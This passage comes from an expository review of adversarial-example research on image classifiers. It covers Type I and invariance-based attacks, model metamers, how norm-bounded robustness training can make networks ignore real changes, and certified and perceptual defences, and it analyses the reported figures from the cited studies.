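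Tang and colleagues ran this attack on a small network with 128 hidden units and a 2.73% error rate on MNIST. In their main example, a handwritten 4 gradually becomes a 5. The network's confidence in "4" drops and then recovers, and the network classifies the final 5 as a 4 with 99.41% confidence. This is a loss of about 0.006, below the target of 0.01.

The search uses the autoencoder's classifier in place of the oracle. Its error rate was 1.36%, half that of the attacked network, but it is still a neural network and could misclassify an unusual image. The example pictures are convincing, but the paper gives no human success rate for the digits.

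### Changing a face without changing the match

People did check the results on faces. The attack targeted FaceNet, a face recogniser that turns each photograph into a list of numbers and treats two photographs as the same person if the distance between their lists is below 1.242. FaceNet was 99.05% accurate on a standard test. The aim was to turn a man's face into a woman's, or the reverse, while FaceNet still matched it to the original. $J_1$ was the distance between the original and altered faces, with a target of 1.00, and the autoencoder's classifier predicted gender.

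Tang and colleagues attacked FaceNet by altering the first 1,000 images in the CelebA validation set. They counted an attack as successful only if FaceNet matched the altered image to the original, the altered image still showed a face, and the two images showed different people of different genders. Thirty annotators judged every condition except the FaceNet match. The average success rate was 69.8%.

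The autoencoder's gender classifier was only 94.9% accurate, so the attacker did not need a better model than the one under attack. The result is harder to interpret as a measure of security, because the images were only 64 pixels wide and Tang and colleagues did not report how many failures came from poor pictures and how many from FaceNet detecting the change. They also produced much sharper faces with the image generator StyleGAN. In six examples, the distance between the first and last face was between 0.63 and 1.05, so FaceNet would accept all six pairs. They did not report a human success rate for these faces, and they could not choose how the face would change.

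### Why the defences missed

Tang and colleagues then tested three defences on both types of attack. The first row of the table uses the middle of three detection thresholds.

| Defence and measure | Clean images | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing on MNIST, share flagged | 10.2% | 12.2% | 77.6–98.0% |
| Feature squeezing on FaceNet, share flagged | 6.4% | 3.2% | 97.1% |
| Logit pairing on MNIST, accuracy | not given | 14.2% | 98.5% |
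| FaceNet retrained on one-step attacks, accuracy | 99.5% | 11.0% | 99.6–100% |
| FaceNet retrained on PGD attacks, accuracy | 99.7% | 14.0% | 99.8–100% |
| FaceNet retrained on Type I attacks, accuracy | 99.0% | 55.4% | 98.7–99.8% |

Feature squeezing detects adversarial examples by running the classifier on both the original image and a simplified copy, made in this case by reducing every pixel to black or white and smoothing the result. If the two outputs differ by more than a threshold, the detector rejects the image. This works against small perturbations because they depend on precise pixel values, so simplifying the image removes them and changes the classifier's answer.

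A Type I example lacks this weakness. The 5 that the network classifies as a 4 consists of ordinary bold strokes, which survive the simplification, so the network is likely to return "4" before and after. The detector flags inputs whose answers change easily, so it is likely to miss this error.

Tang and colleagues report no significant difference between the detection rates for Type I and clean images. This is a fair description of the results at the middle threshold, where the detector flagged 61 of 500 Type I examples and 51 of 500 clean digits. At the lowest threshold, it flagged 153 Type I examples and 117 clean digits, a gap unlikely to arise by chance if the two sets were independent. The detector may therefore be weakly sensitive to the attack, but it would be of little practical use at that threshold because it also rejects almost a quarter of clean digits.

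Adversarial logit pairing adds a training loss that grows with the difference between the network's output scores for an original image and for its attacked version, so the network learns to give both the same output. This is correct when both images show a 4. But if the attack has turned the 4 into a 5, the loss trains the network to treat a 4 and a 5 alike, which is the error that the attacker exploits.

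The paper does not make clear whether the network was trained on Type I or Type II pairs, so the 14.2% accuracy is ambiguous. If the network was trained on Type II pairs, the result shows that the protection did not carry over to Type I. If it was trained on Type I pairs, the result shows that the loss itself does harm.

### Retraining on Type I examples

A defender can avoid the problem with logit pairing by training on the altered image with its new label. Tang and colleagues did this for FaceNet, retraining it on ordinary faces and a random half of the attack images, then testing it on the other half. Accuracy on unseen Type I examples was 55.4%, compared with 11.0% and 14.0% after retraining on the two kinds of Type II example. Training on Type I examples was the only defence in the paper that made much difference, and it hardly affected accuracy on ordinary faces.

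In the same table, the network retrained on Type I examples also scored 98.7% and 99.8% on Type II examples, although it had never been trained on any. The network retrained on Type II examples did well on only one type. This difference is more likely to arise because all the test images were made against the original FaceNet than because Type I training protects against both attacks. Small perturbations are tuned to a network's exact parameters, so almost any retraining could make old ones fail. Accuracy near 100% on such images is therefore weak evidence of how a retrained network would do if an attacker ran the attack again on it.

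This makes the low Type I scores more informative than the high Type II ones. The altered faces still fooled the retrained networks most of the time, even though nobody had adapted them to those networks. The 55.4% probably overestimates robustness, because an attacker could search for new faces that fool the retrained network, which Tang and colleagues did not try. On the other hand, they do not say whether they removed the roughly 30% of altered faces that had failed the earlier test. If some of those still showed the original person, a perfect recogniser would have scored below 100%.

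### Moving one photograph towards another

An autoencoder that generates good digits may generate poor photographs. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) avoided this limitation by using a real photograph as the target. Their search starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards the target image, such as a Scottish terrier, while the network's confidence in "goose" stays high.

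The method depends on a fact about gradients. The gradient g of the loss is the direction in which the loss for "goose" changes fastest, and a small step at right angles to it leaves the loss almost unchanged. If Δ is the difference between the target and the current image, the search takes a step

$$\eta\left(\Delta-\frac{\Delta\cdot g}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right),$$

which is the part of Δ at right angles to g, scaled down by η. With only two pixels, Δ = (3, 4) and g = (1, 0), the search drops the 3 and moves along (0, 4). An image has thousands of pixels and the gradient rules out only one direction, so nearly all of the change towards the terrier remains available. After each step, the search makes a small correction to restore any lost confidence, and it stops if confidence has fallen too far.

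With a standard ResNet-50 network, the final image was almost indistinguishable from the terrier, but the network still classified it as a goose with very high confidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated this for about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five targets each. They measured similarity automatically, without human judges, but an image this close to a photograph of a terrier almost certainly shows a terrier.

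It could also be called a Type II example, since an attacker who started from the terrier would have needed only a small change to get the answer "goose". For the standard ResNet-50, the largest pixel difference from the target was 0.046 on average, or about 12 steps out of 255. The search adds evidence about the images in between. When Balasubramanian and colleagues blended the goose with the final image in varying proportions, the network's average confidence in "goose" was 0.96. In ordinary targeted attacks, confidence falls almost to zero midway along such a path.

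Adversarial training did not remove the problem. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255, yet the search still produced images that looked very much like their targets. The largest pixel difference from the target averaged 0.746, far outside the norm ball. The network was also confident over a wider area than the standard network, with an average confidence in the source class of 0.83, compared with 0.56, across blends of the source with two final images.

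Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to real changes, but their evidence is less clear for their other architecture, a vision transformer called DeiT-S. Adversarial training lowered the same average from 0.68 to 0.59 for this model. The final images also showed visible traces of the source after adversarial training, which suggests that the search was more constrained.

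They also doubt that simple training fixes would work. If the network confused geese only with terriers, a defender could train it on more pairs of geese and terriers. But the search succeeded for arbitrary pairs of classes, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs.

### Images that turn into noise

Other attacks don't require the final image to show something else. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, reverse the usual gradient attack. Their search moves the image far from the original while lowering the loss for the original class, so the network becomes more confident as the picture degrades. They tried changes of 8 to 80 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

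With the largest changes, the attacked network kept its original answer for between 43.5% and 94.4% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, depending on the network and the version of the attack. Three other networks gave that answer less than 4% of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial examples often fool several networks. This suggests that each altered image relies on quirks of the attacked network.

The "success rate" in this work counts every image on which the network keeps its answer, whether or not that answer is still correct. It was close to 100% for changes of up to 16, but the main outlines of the object are still visible at that size, so the network may still be right. At 80 the images look like noise, so they have no true class, like fooling images. Nie and colleagues did not test any defences or use human judges.

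Type I attacks also work on models that produce images. *Type I Attack for Generative Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2020) targets an autoencoder, which compresses a picture and rebuilds it. The attack turns a handwritten 1 into a meaningless pattern, but the autoencoder still rebuilds a clean 1. On MNIST, the original and attacked inputs differed by 0.611 on average (as a root mean square, with brightness from 0 to 1), while the rebuilt images differed by only 0.059, less than the autoencoder's ordinary reconstruction error of 0.099. On faces, FaceNet matched the rebuilt pairs with an average distance of 0.453, well inside its threshold. Sun and colleagues warn that this could matter where autoencoders compress information, because a corrupted input could come out looking clean.

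### Model metamers

Vision scientists arrived at similar images for a different reason. They use "metamers" to mean physically different stimuli that look the same to people, such as two mixtures of light that appear the same colour. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) defines a model metamer as an input that produces nearly the same activity as a natural image or sound at a chosen stage of a network. If a network ignores the same differences that people ignore, people should recognise its metamers.

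To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded the activity that a photograph produced at one stage of a network. They then adjusted random noise until it produced matching activity at that stage. Later stages depend only on that activity, so they match too, and the network gives the same answer. This condition is stricter than in most Type I attacks, which require only the same answer. The team kept a metamer only if it matched the photograph much more closely at that stage than random pairs of images match each other, and if the network put it in the photograph's class.

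Volunteers then chose which of 16 categories each image belonged to. They could often recognise metamers from the early stages, but for the final stages of ten standard image networks they did little better than chance (about 6%). Many of these images looked like noise. Networks that learn without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained to rely less on texture. Similarly, listeners could not identify words in metamers from the late stages of two speech networks, although the networks still could.

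Unlike Tang and colleagues' faces, most late-stage metamers do not show a different object, so they are not Type I examples under the stricter definition that Tramèr and colleagues use. They are better evidence of how common the underlying weakness is. Feather and colleagues only matched the network's activity, without searching for images that people would misread, and the images were still usually unrecognisable.

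In every case, people recognised metamers from adversarially trained image networks more often than those from standard ones. Training on random noise of the same size did not have this effect. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (the correlation was 0.31). Some part of the training seems to help, but a network's robustness score does not indicate how much.

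This is compatible with the ResNet-50 results of Balasubramanian and colleagues because the two methods test different things. A metamer search starts from noise and shows what a network typically fails to distinguish from the original. The search from goose to terrier looks for one particular route to another class. Adversarial training could stop a network from accepting many meaningless images as a goose and still leave a route to the terrier.

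Metamers also tend to be specific to one network. Feather and colleagues found that how well other networks recognised a metamer was a good predictor of how well people did. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) therefore made metamers that matched several networks, switching between the networks every ten steps. Late-stage metamers of single networks were still unrecognisable, but those made with a group of convolutional networks were recognisable, at least to the classifiers that scored them. Groups of standard vision transformers did not show the same improvement.

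A defender might therefore compare the answers of several different networks, which could expose noise-like images that only one of them accepts. It is less clear that this would catch an image an attacker designed to show another object and fool all the networks. None of these studies tested such a defence.

### A small literature

Few papers study these attacks under the Type I name, although the wider literature on attacks and defences already included thousands of papers by 2021. *Type-I Generative Adversarial Attack* (2023) notes that the attacks had received limited attention, and attributes networks' vulnerability to overlap between classes in their internal features. In 2025, Nie and colleagues presented large changes that leave the model's answer the same as a new type of adversarial example, without citing Tang and colleagues. There is little sign of new Type I attacks in 2026,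 or of an established defence against them.

Some later work uses the weakness to protect privacy. Su and colleagues disguise stored face photographs and train a separate "key" network that recovers the originals. They tested the method on four face recognisers. *Exploiting Type I Adversarial Examples to Hide Data Information* (2024) also uses Type I examples to conceal private data. Both applications depend on a network accepting images that people would reject, so a successful defence against that behaviour could stop them working.

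Research on metamers is more active. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to graph neural networks, and *MAME* (2025) uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers. These projects mainly aim to compare artificial networks with human perception and seldom measure what an attacker could do or whether a defence would stop it.

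## How robustness to small perturbations can make a model ignore real changes

Adversarial training and certification both aim to make a classifier give the same answer throughout the norm ball around each image. If the ball around a handwritten 3 contains an image that people read as a 5, a classifier that fully achieves this will call the 5 a 3. Tramèr and colleagues found many such images of digits, within perturbation limits that defences were claimed to withstand. They argue that training a model to resist small perturbations can make it worse at detecting real changes. The evidence for this is good for digits and mixed for photographs.

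### The smallest change of class

Tramèr and colleagues start from the smallest perturbation that would move an input x out of its true class y and into another. Its size is

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{O}(x')\neq y\ \text{ and }\ \mathcal{O}(x')\neq\bot.$$

This is the distance from x to the nearest input that people would put in a different class, not counting inputs that people cannot label.

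Take the 3 that becomes a 5 when an attacker changes 20 pixels, and suppose that no smaller change would give it a new class. Under the $\ell_0$ norm, $\varepsilon^*$ is then 20. Suppose also that moving the 3 sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels. It is still a 3. A defender has to choose a budget:

- With a budget of 19, the ball contains no other digit, so a constant answer does no harm. But the shifted 3 lies outside the ball, and the model may misclassify it.
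- With a budget of 40, the ball contains both the shifted 3 and the 5. A model that answers "3" throughout is right about the first and wrong about the second.
- With a budget of 30, the ball contains the 5 but not the shifted 3. The model is certain to get the 5 wrong and may get the shifted 3 wrong too.

No perturbation budget guarantees the right answer on both images, because the 5 is closer to the original than the shifted 3 is under the norm. Removing the problem in general would require a distance measure that always puts an image closer to images with the same true label than to images with a different one, and building that is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

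Low robust error therefore cannot guarantee that a classifier gets both images right, although a classifier need not fail on either, since people get both right. A defender could choose the budget of 19 and teach the model about shifted digits in some other way. In practice, $\varepsilon^*$ also varies from image to image, while a defence normally uses one budget for the whole dataset.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example of what happens when the limit on pixel changes is too large. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the classifier first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. If the original digit is pure black and white, changing each pixel by up to 0.4 cannot affect the answer. But an attacker can add grey strokes of brightness 0.4 that make a 1 look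 like a 4 to people. The first step erases the new strokes, so the classifier still returns 1.

### Changing a digit within the budget

Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know how many real digits have an image of another class nearby. Their $\ell_0$ attack copies clusters of pixels from the nearest training image of another class. In one example, the differences between an 8 and the nearest 3 formed three clusters, but copying just one made the 8 look like a 3. Discarding unnecessary clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of their 784 pixels.

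The $\ell_\infty$ attack moves every pixel towards the chosen digit, but by no more than the budget. With a budget of 0.3, new strokes on a black background are a faint grey. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label.

| Attack | Budget | Images that people put in a new class |
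|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$, automated | No fixed limit | 55% |
| $\ell_\infty$, automated | 0.3 | 21% |
| $\ell_\infty$, handmade | 0.3 | 26% |
| $\ell_\infty$, automated | 0.4 | 37% |
| $\ell_\infty$, handmade | 0.4 | 88% |

The last two rows show that the automated attack misses many possible changes of class, so its success rate underestimates how many digits have an image of another class within the budget. At 0.3, the budget that Mądry and colleagues used, working by hand raised the rate only slightly. Roughly a quarter of the digits can be changed to another class at that budget, though most may be safe.

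### A valid certificate and a wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues certified a network as robust on 87% of the MNIST test images at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on their 100 automated images at the same budget. It returned the original test label for 96 of them, as expected from the certificate, but its labels matched those of the human judges on only 63 (their paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade images, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, about chance for ten classes.

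The certificate is mathematically correct. If it covers a test image of a 1, the network provably returns 1 for every image in the ball around it, including one to which an attacker has added grey strokes until people read it as a 4. Certified accuracy counts that answer as a success because it compares the network's answer with the label of the original image.

If the handmade images are typical, 88% of digits have an image of another class within the budget. The certificate covers 87% of digits, so at least 75% must be in both groups. For each of these, the network must misclassify some image within the budget. Its robust accuracy, judged by what people see, would therefore be at most 25%, although its certified accuracy is 87%. The estimate rests on only 50 handmade images, but the gap is too wide for sampling error to explain.

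### Robust and undefended models compared

A model could also fail on these images because they are faint or odd, regardless of how it was trained. Tramèr and colleagues therefore compared defended models with an undefended one, using only images that people had assigned to a new class. The first column of results below gives ordinary robust accuracy, measured against the original labels. The other three show how often each model agreed with people about the new class. Binary-ABS is a defence by Schott and colleagues.

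| Model | Robust accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ 0.3 | Agreement, $\ell_0$ images | Agreement, $\ell_\infty$ 0.3 images | Agreement, $\ell_\infty$ 0.4 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.3 | 92% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, $\ell_2$ budget 2 | 1% | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The undefended model did best on all three sets but was still unreliable, agreeing with people on only a third of the images made at a budget of 0.3. The sets are small because most attempts at that budget failed to change what people saw.

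Some of the difference follows from the definition of robustness. A model that returns the original label everywhere in a ball must be wrong about any image of another class in that ball, which accounts for the 0% agreement of the network trained at 0.3 on images made at 0.3. Results outside the budget that a model was trained for are more informative. The $\ell_2$ network had almost no resistance to ordinary $\ell_\infty$ attacks, yet it missed 95% of the class changes made at 0.3.

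Networks trained at different $\ell_\infty$ budgets gave a similar result. The larger the training budget, the less often a network's label for a changed image matched the new class people gave it. A network trained at 0.2 classified only 6% of images correctly under an ordinary attack at 0.3, but was worse than the undefended network at recognising class changes of 0.3 or more. Even training at budgets below 0.1 made networks worse at this. Training therefore made networks miss real changes larger than the budget, even though their robustness to harmless changes stopped near it.

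### Features that are too robust

A network can learn to ignore real changes without losing accuracy on the test set, partly because MNIST contains few images that would expose the mistake. Its digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so a 1 turned into a 4 by faint grey strokes would be unusual there. Training can make the network give the same answer throughout a large ball around a training image if no training image of another class lies inside that ball.

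The network must also have another feature to rely on. Tramèr and colleagues call a feature overly robust if it predicts the label within a dataset and resists large perturbations, but does not determine what people see. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This number should have little to do with whether a picture shows an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good clue, and it remains useful under perturbations of 0.4.

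They also constructed a simple task to make the problem precise. In a reduced version, each input has two coordinates. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second is 1 or −1, and in the real world its sign matches the true label only 50.5% of the time. But whoever compiles the dataset leaves out unusual cases, so in the dataset the second coordinate's sign matches the label about 95.5% of the time.

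At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.99, an attacker can always reverse the sign of the first coordinate but never that of the second. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate therefore has a robust accuracy of 0%, while one that uses only the second has 95.5%. Yet the first classifier is always right. If the attacker moves (0.5, 1) to (−0.1, 1), the true label becomes negative. The first classifier returns "negative" and the second "positive", but the robust error formula uses the old label and so counts the first as wrong. A defender who chose by robust accuracy would pick the second classifier, which misses the change in the true label.

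The full version of the task has many more coordinates, each a weak clue to the label. Cleaning the data strengthens these clues too, and an ordinary classifier that adds them up becomes vulnerable to tiny perturbations. So the same unrepresentative dataset can make one classifier too sensitive and another too invariant.

### Augmentation and training on both attacks

If a defender knows that a feature is irrelevant, they can stop a network from relying on it through data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the data that keep their original labels. In the two-coordinate task, randomly changing the sign of the second coordinate would make it useless for predicting the label, so the network would have to learn to use the first.

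Tramèr and colleagues trained digit classifiers on images that were slightly rotated and shifted, then perturbed by an $\ell_\infty$ attack. These networks matched human judgements about class changes more often than networks trained without the rotations and shifts, but they were harder to train to high robust accuracy at large budgets. A leaderboard would rank them lower for this, even though high robust accuracy at budgets large enough to change the class is a sign that a model ignores real changes. Augmentation was only a partial remedy, since networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one.

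A defender could instead train on the class-changing images. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, asked ten people to label 500 images from the automated attack and added these images to the training data. They tested the networks on the handmade images.

| Training | Clean images | PGD attack at 0.3 | Class-changing images |
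|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then class-changing images | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds of attack together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The first two rows show the same trade-off in a separately trained network, though not on new test images. Training on both attacks together reduced the trade-off. If an attacker used each type half the time, average accuracy would be 75.0%, compared with 73.4% after adversarial training alone. This small gain came from only 500 extra images.

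The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the ordinary network with the labels supplied by the attack algorithm, its accuracy on clean digits fell to 7.9%. The need for human labels makes the method hard to extend to large collections of photographs, where people would have to label many more images.

### Whether people still recognise attacked photographs

The standard budgets for photographs are much smaller than those for digits. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03. Tramèr and colleagues expected the trade-off to appear in photographs only once networks could resist larger perturbations. They cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10.

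Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, place the border lower. They treat 8/255 as safe, but show a frog that an attack at 16/255 has made look partly like a deer. Standard adversarial training would still teach the network to classify this image as a frog. When they raised the perturbation limit used in training from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy on clean images fell from 81.1% to 64.9%. They attribute such losses to conflicting labels. The drop is indirect evidence for this, since larger perturbations could make training harder even if every label stayed correct.

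Their own method uses softer targets for strongly perturbed images. It trains the network towards a blend of its predictions for the clean image and for a heavily perturbed one, so the frog's target can include some "deer". The method needs no human labels because it uses the network's predictions in place of the oracle's, so it can also repeat the network's mistakes.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked whether 8/255 is safe. Their best network classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack, a record at the time. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the other 2,629 attacked images. The team called an image valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or about 7% of the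 test set.

In 39% of the invalid images, or roughly 280, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, so the attack appears to have changed the class within the standard budget. The other invalid images showed no clear object. If people correctly labelled every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. The team's projections for ever larger networks and datasets also level off near 90%.

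The network changed its answer on these 280 images, and most of the people agreed with the new one, so the images are not examples of a network ignoring a real change. But the benchmark counts the new answer as an error, so a network could score better on these images only by becoming less responsive than people are. This shows that the standard score rewards excessive invariance, but it does not show that existing networks have it.

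The 7% is also uncertain because the raters were few and belonged to the research team. They also made mistakes on the clean versions of the same images, although they did about 25% worse after the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing the invalid images from the benchmark, which would raise their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

Larger photographs show a similar effect, but only at larger budgets. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) adversarially trained a network at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 and used it to alter ImageNet photographs. When the budget for altering the photographs was 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size made with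 an ordinary network had little effect on people.

A perturbation with a norm of 30, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in one of these photographs, changes each value by only about 20/255. That norm is still ten times the network's training budget, so the result does not show that training at 3 taught the network wrong labels. Perturbations had to be about twice as strong to change people's answers as often as they changed the answers of similar networks, so the robust networks were more sensitive than people on these images.

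### Whether robust models of photographs ignore more

When Balasubramanian and colleagues altered one photograph to bring it closer to another, adversarial training made ResNet-50 confident over a wider range of blended images. But by LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, it also made both of their architectures harder to fool with a real change. The altered photograph ended further from the target, with the distance rising from 0.002 to 0.057 for ResNet-50 and from 0.024 to 0.219 for the vision transformer.

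Tramèr and colleagues mention a result that seems to conflict with theirs. Engstrom and colleagues found that it is hard to make images of different classes produce nearly the same internal activity in robust networks, but easy in ordinary ones. The two findings are compatible because a network's internal activity can change while its final answer stays the same.

A network that just multiplies its input by a matrix helps to explain why robustness need not always make a model ignore real changes. The matrix's largest and smallest singular values are the most and the least that a perturbation of length 1 can move the output. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that these two numbers are independent for matrices in general, so a defender could reduce the largest without changing the smallest. Balasubramanian and colleagues consider matrices in which the two are far apart, say 10 and 0.1. If training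 divides every entry of the matrix by 10, they become 1 and 0.01. The network is then less sensitive to harmful noise, but it also barely responds to some changes that may matter.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared robust networks with people. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, on each of which two of four adversarially trained ImageNet networks confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' answers. Each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made so that it would disagree with another network. The majority answer among the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

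The average had to be 50%, because the two networks always gave opposite answers and a person could agree with only one. All four networks did equally badly, which the design did not guarantee. The results for 17 other robust networks, which played no part in making the pictures, are easier to interpret. Their answers matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

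Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between robust accuracy and agreement with people among those 17 networks. If greater robustness generally made networks ignore what people notice, the more robust ones might have agreed with people less, but 17 networks are too few to detect a modest effect. The pictures also lay outside any norm ball, and the experiment included no undefended networks.

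## Defences built for more than a norm ball

Some defences address attacks that leave the norm ball. Researchers have trained networks to withstand warping, recolouring, changes of lighting and images from generative models, and have proved that networks withstand a few kinds of change. Such defences are much rarer than norm-bounded ones. Naderi, Goli and Kasaei (2021) write in *Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Three Parameteres* that most defences were norm-bounded because most attacks were.

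Adversarial training does not require a norm ball. The perturbation set S(x) can be any collection of altered versions of x that should keep its label. A defender worried about larger changes has to describe a suitable set, then either search it for images the model gets wrong or prove that the model is robust over the whole set. Researchers have tried sets that are larger than a small norm ball or closer to what people notice, but nearly all of them still have a boundary.

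### Warps, rotations and brightness

Naderi and colleagues trained networks on geometrically warped images. Their attack picks three points on the edge of an image and moves each to between 0.2 and 1 times its original distance from the centre. This tilts, stretches or shrinks the picture, much as a change of camera angle would. A second network penalises results that look unnatural. The attack lowered accuracy by an average of 73% on six datasets. They report that training on the warped images made networks more robust to random transformations, which are an easier test than warps that an attacker has searched for.

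A certificate gives stronger evidence because it covers every transformation in a stated range. *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing, 2020) describes certificates for blurring, shifting, rotating and resizing an image, and for changing its brightness and contrast. It also allows for an additional $\ell_2$ perturbation. Earlier certifiers such as DeepG and Semantify-NN had covered some semantic transformations, but *TSS* claims the first rigorous certificates of this kind on the full ImageNet dataset.

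Smoothing can work for a transformation such as a change in brightness. Ordinary randomized smoothing adds separate noise to every pixel. A version for brightness adds the same random number to every pixel and takes a vote over many such copies. If an attacker has brightened the picture by b, the random shifts are centred on b instead of 0. The earlier argument about overlapping clouds of noisy copies then applies to one number instead of thousands.

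Suppose the random brightness shift has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the winning class gets at least 90% of the votes. The certified radius is then 0.256, so the answer stays the same for any uniform change of up to about a quarter of the brightness range (ignoring pixels that reach pure black or white). Changing all 150,528 values in a standard ImageNet picture by 0.256 produces a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of about 99. Cohen and colleagues' pixel-noise certificates covered only 12% of ImageNet images at a norm of 3.

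The certificate can cover large changes because it covers them in only a few directions. It covers making the whole picture uniformly brighter or darker, but it does not cover an attacker brightening only the left half.

Rotation is harder to certify because a computer has to interpolate between pixels when it turns an image. A turn of 10 degrees followed by a turn of 5 therefore does not give exactly the same picture as a single turn of 15, and the proof has to allow for this difference. The proof also covers the angles that an attack would miss if it tried only 20 fixed angles.

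A certificate for one set of perturbations gives no protection outside it. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, tested a classifier with an $\ell_2$ smoothing certificate on images they had altered with a generative model. Its accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% on images with changes to fine detail and 21.7% on images with changes to style. They describe this as breaking the certified defence, but they also report that the altered images were far from the originals in norm, so the theorem still holds.

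### Bounding what people notice

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) wanted a single set of altered images that would include many kinds of change. Their defence addresses attacks that people cannot perceive, not unrestricted attacks, which may alter an image visibly. The ideal set would contain every image that looks the same as the original to a person. Nobody can compute that set, so they approximate it with LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference.

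To compare two images, LPIPS runs both through a neural network and records the activity of its layers. After rescaling, this activity becomes one long list of numbers, φ(x), for each image. The distance is

$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2,$$

and the perturbation set contains every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. This is still an $\ell_2$ limit, applied to a network's activity instead of the pixels.

Gilmer and colleagues had warned against relying on one neural network to judge attacks on another, so it matters whether LPIPS distance matches human perception. Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers 2,800 pairs of images, each an original and an altered version. The workers saw each image for one second, with a quarter-second gap, and said whether the two were the same. An attack counted as more perceptible the more often workers said "different". Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths,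 average perceptibility had a correlation of 0.94 with average LPIPS distance, computed with an older network called AlexNet. This is good evidence that LPIPS distance tracks visibility on average. However, Laidlaw and colleagues did not ask workers what the altered images showed, and the result does not establish that LPIPS is accurate for an image that an attacker has designed to exploit it.

The new set is also harder to search, because no simple formula returns an image to it after a step outside. The strongest of their attacks, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), uses a penalty instead:

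$$\max_{x'}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x'),y)-\lambda\max\{0,\ d(x,x')-\epsilon\}.$$

The penalty is zero inside the set, where the search is only for an image that the classifier gets wrong. Outside the set, the penalty grows with the excess distance. The attack adjusts the penalty's weight, λ, until it finds a misclassified image within the limit. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses a faster version, so training takes little longer than ordinary adversarial training. This version sets λ on a fixed schedule and may exceed the limit slightly.

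Laidlaw and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class. The table gives accuracy under five attacks that PAT did not use in training, then the share of images classified correctly under all five, then accuracy under LPA.

| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
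| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

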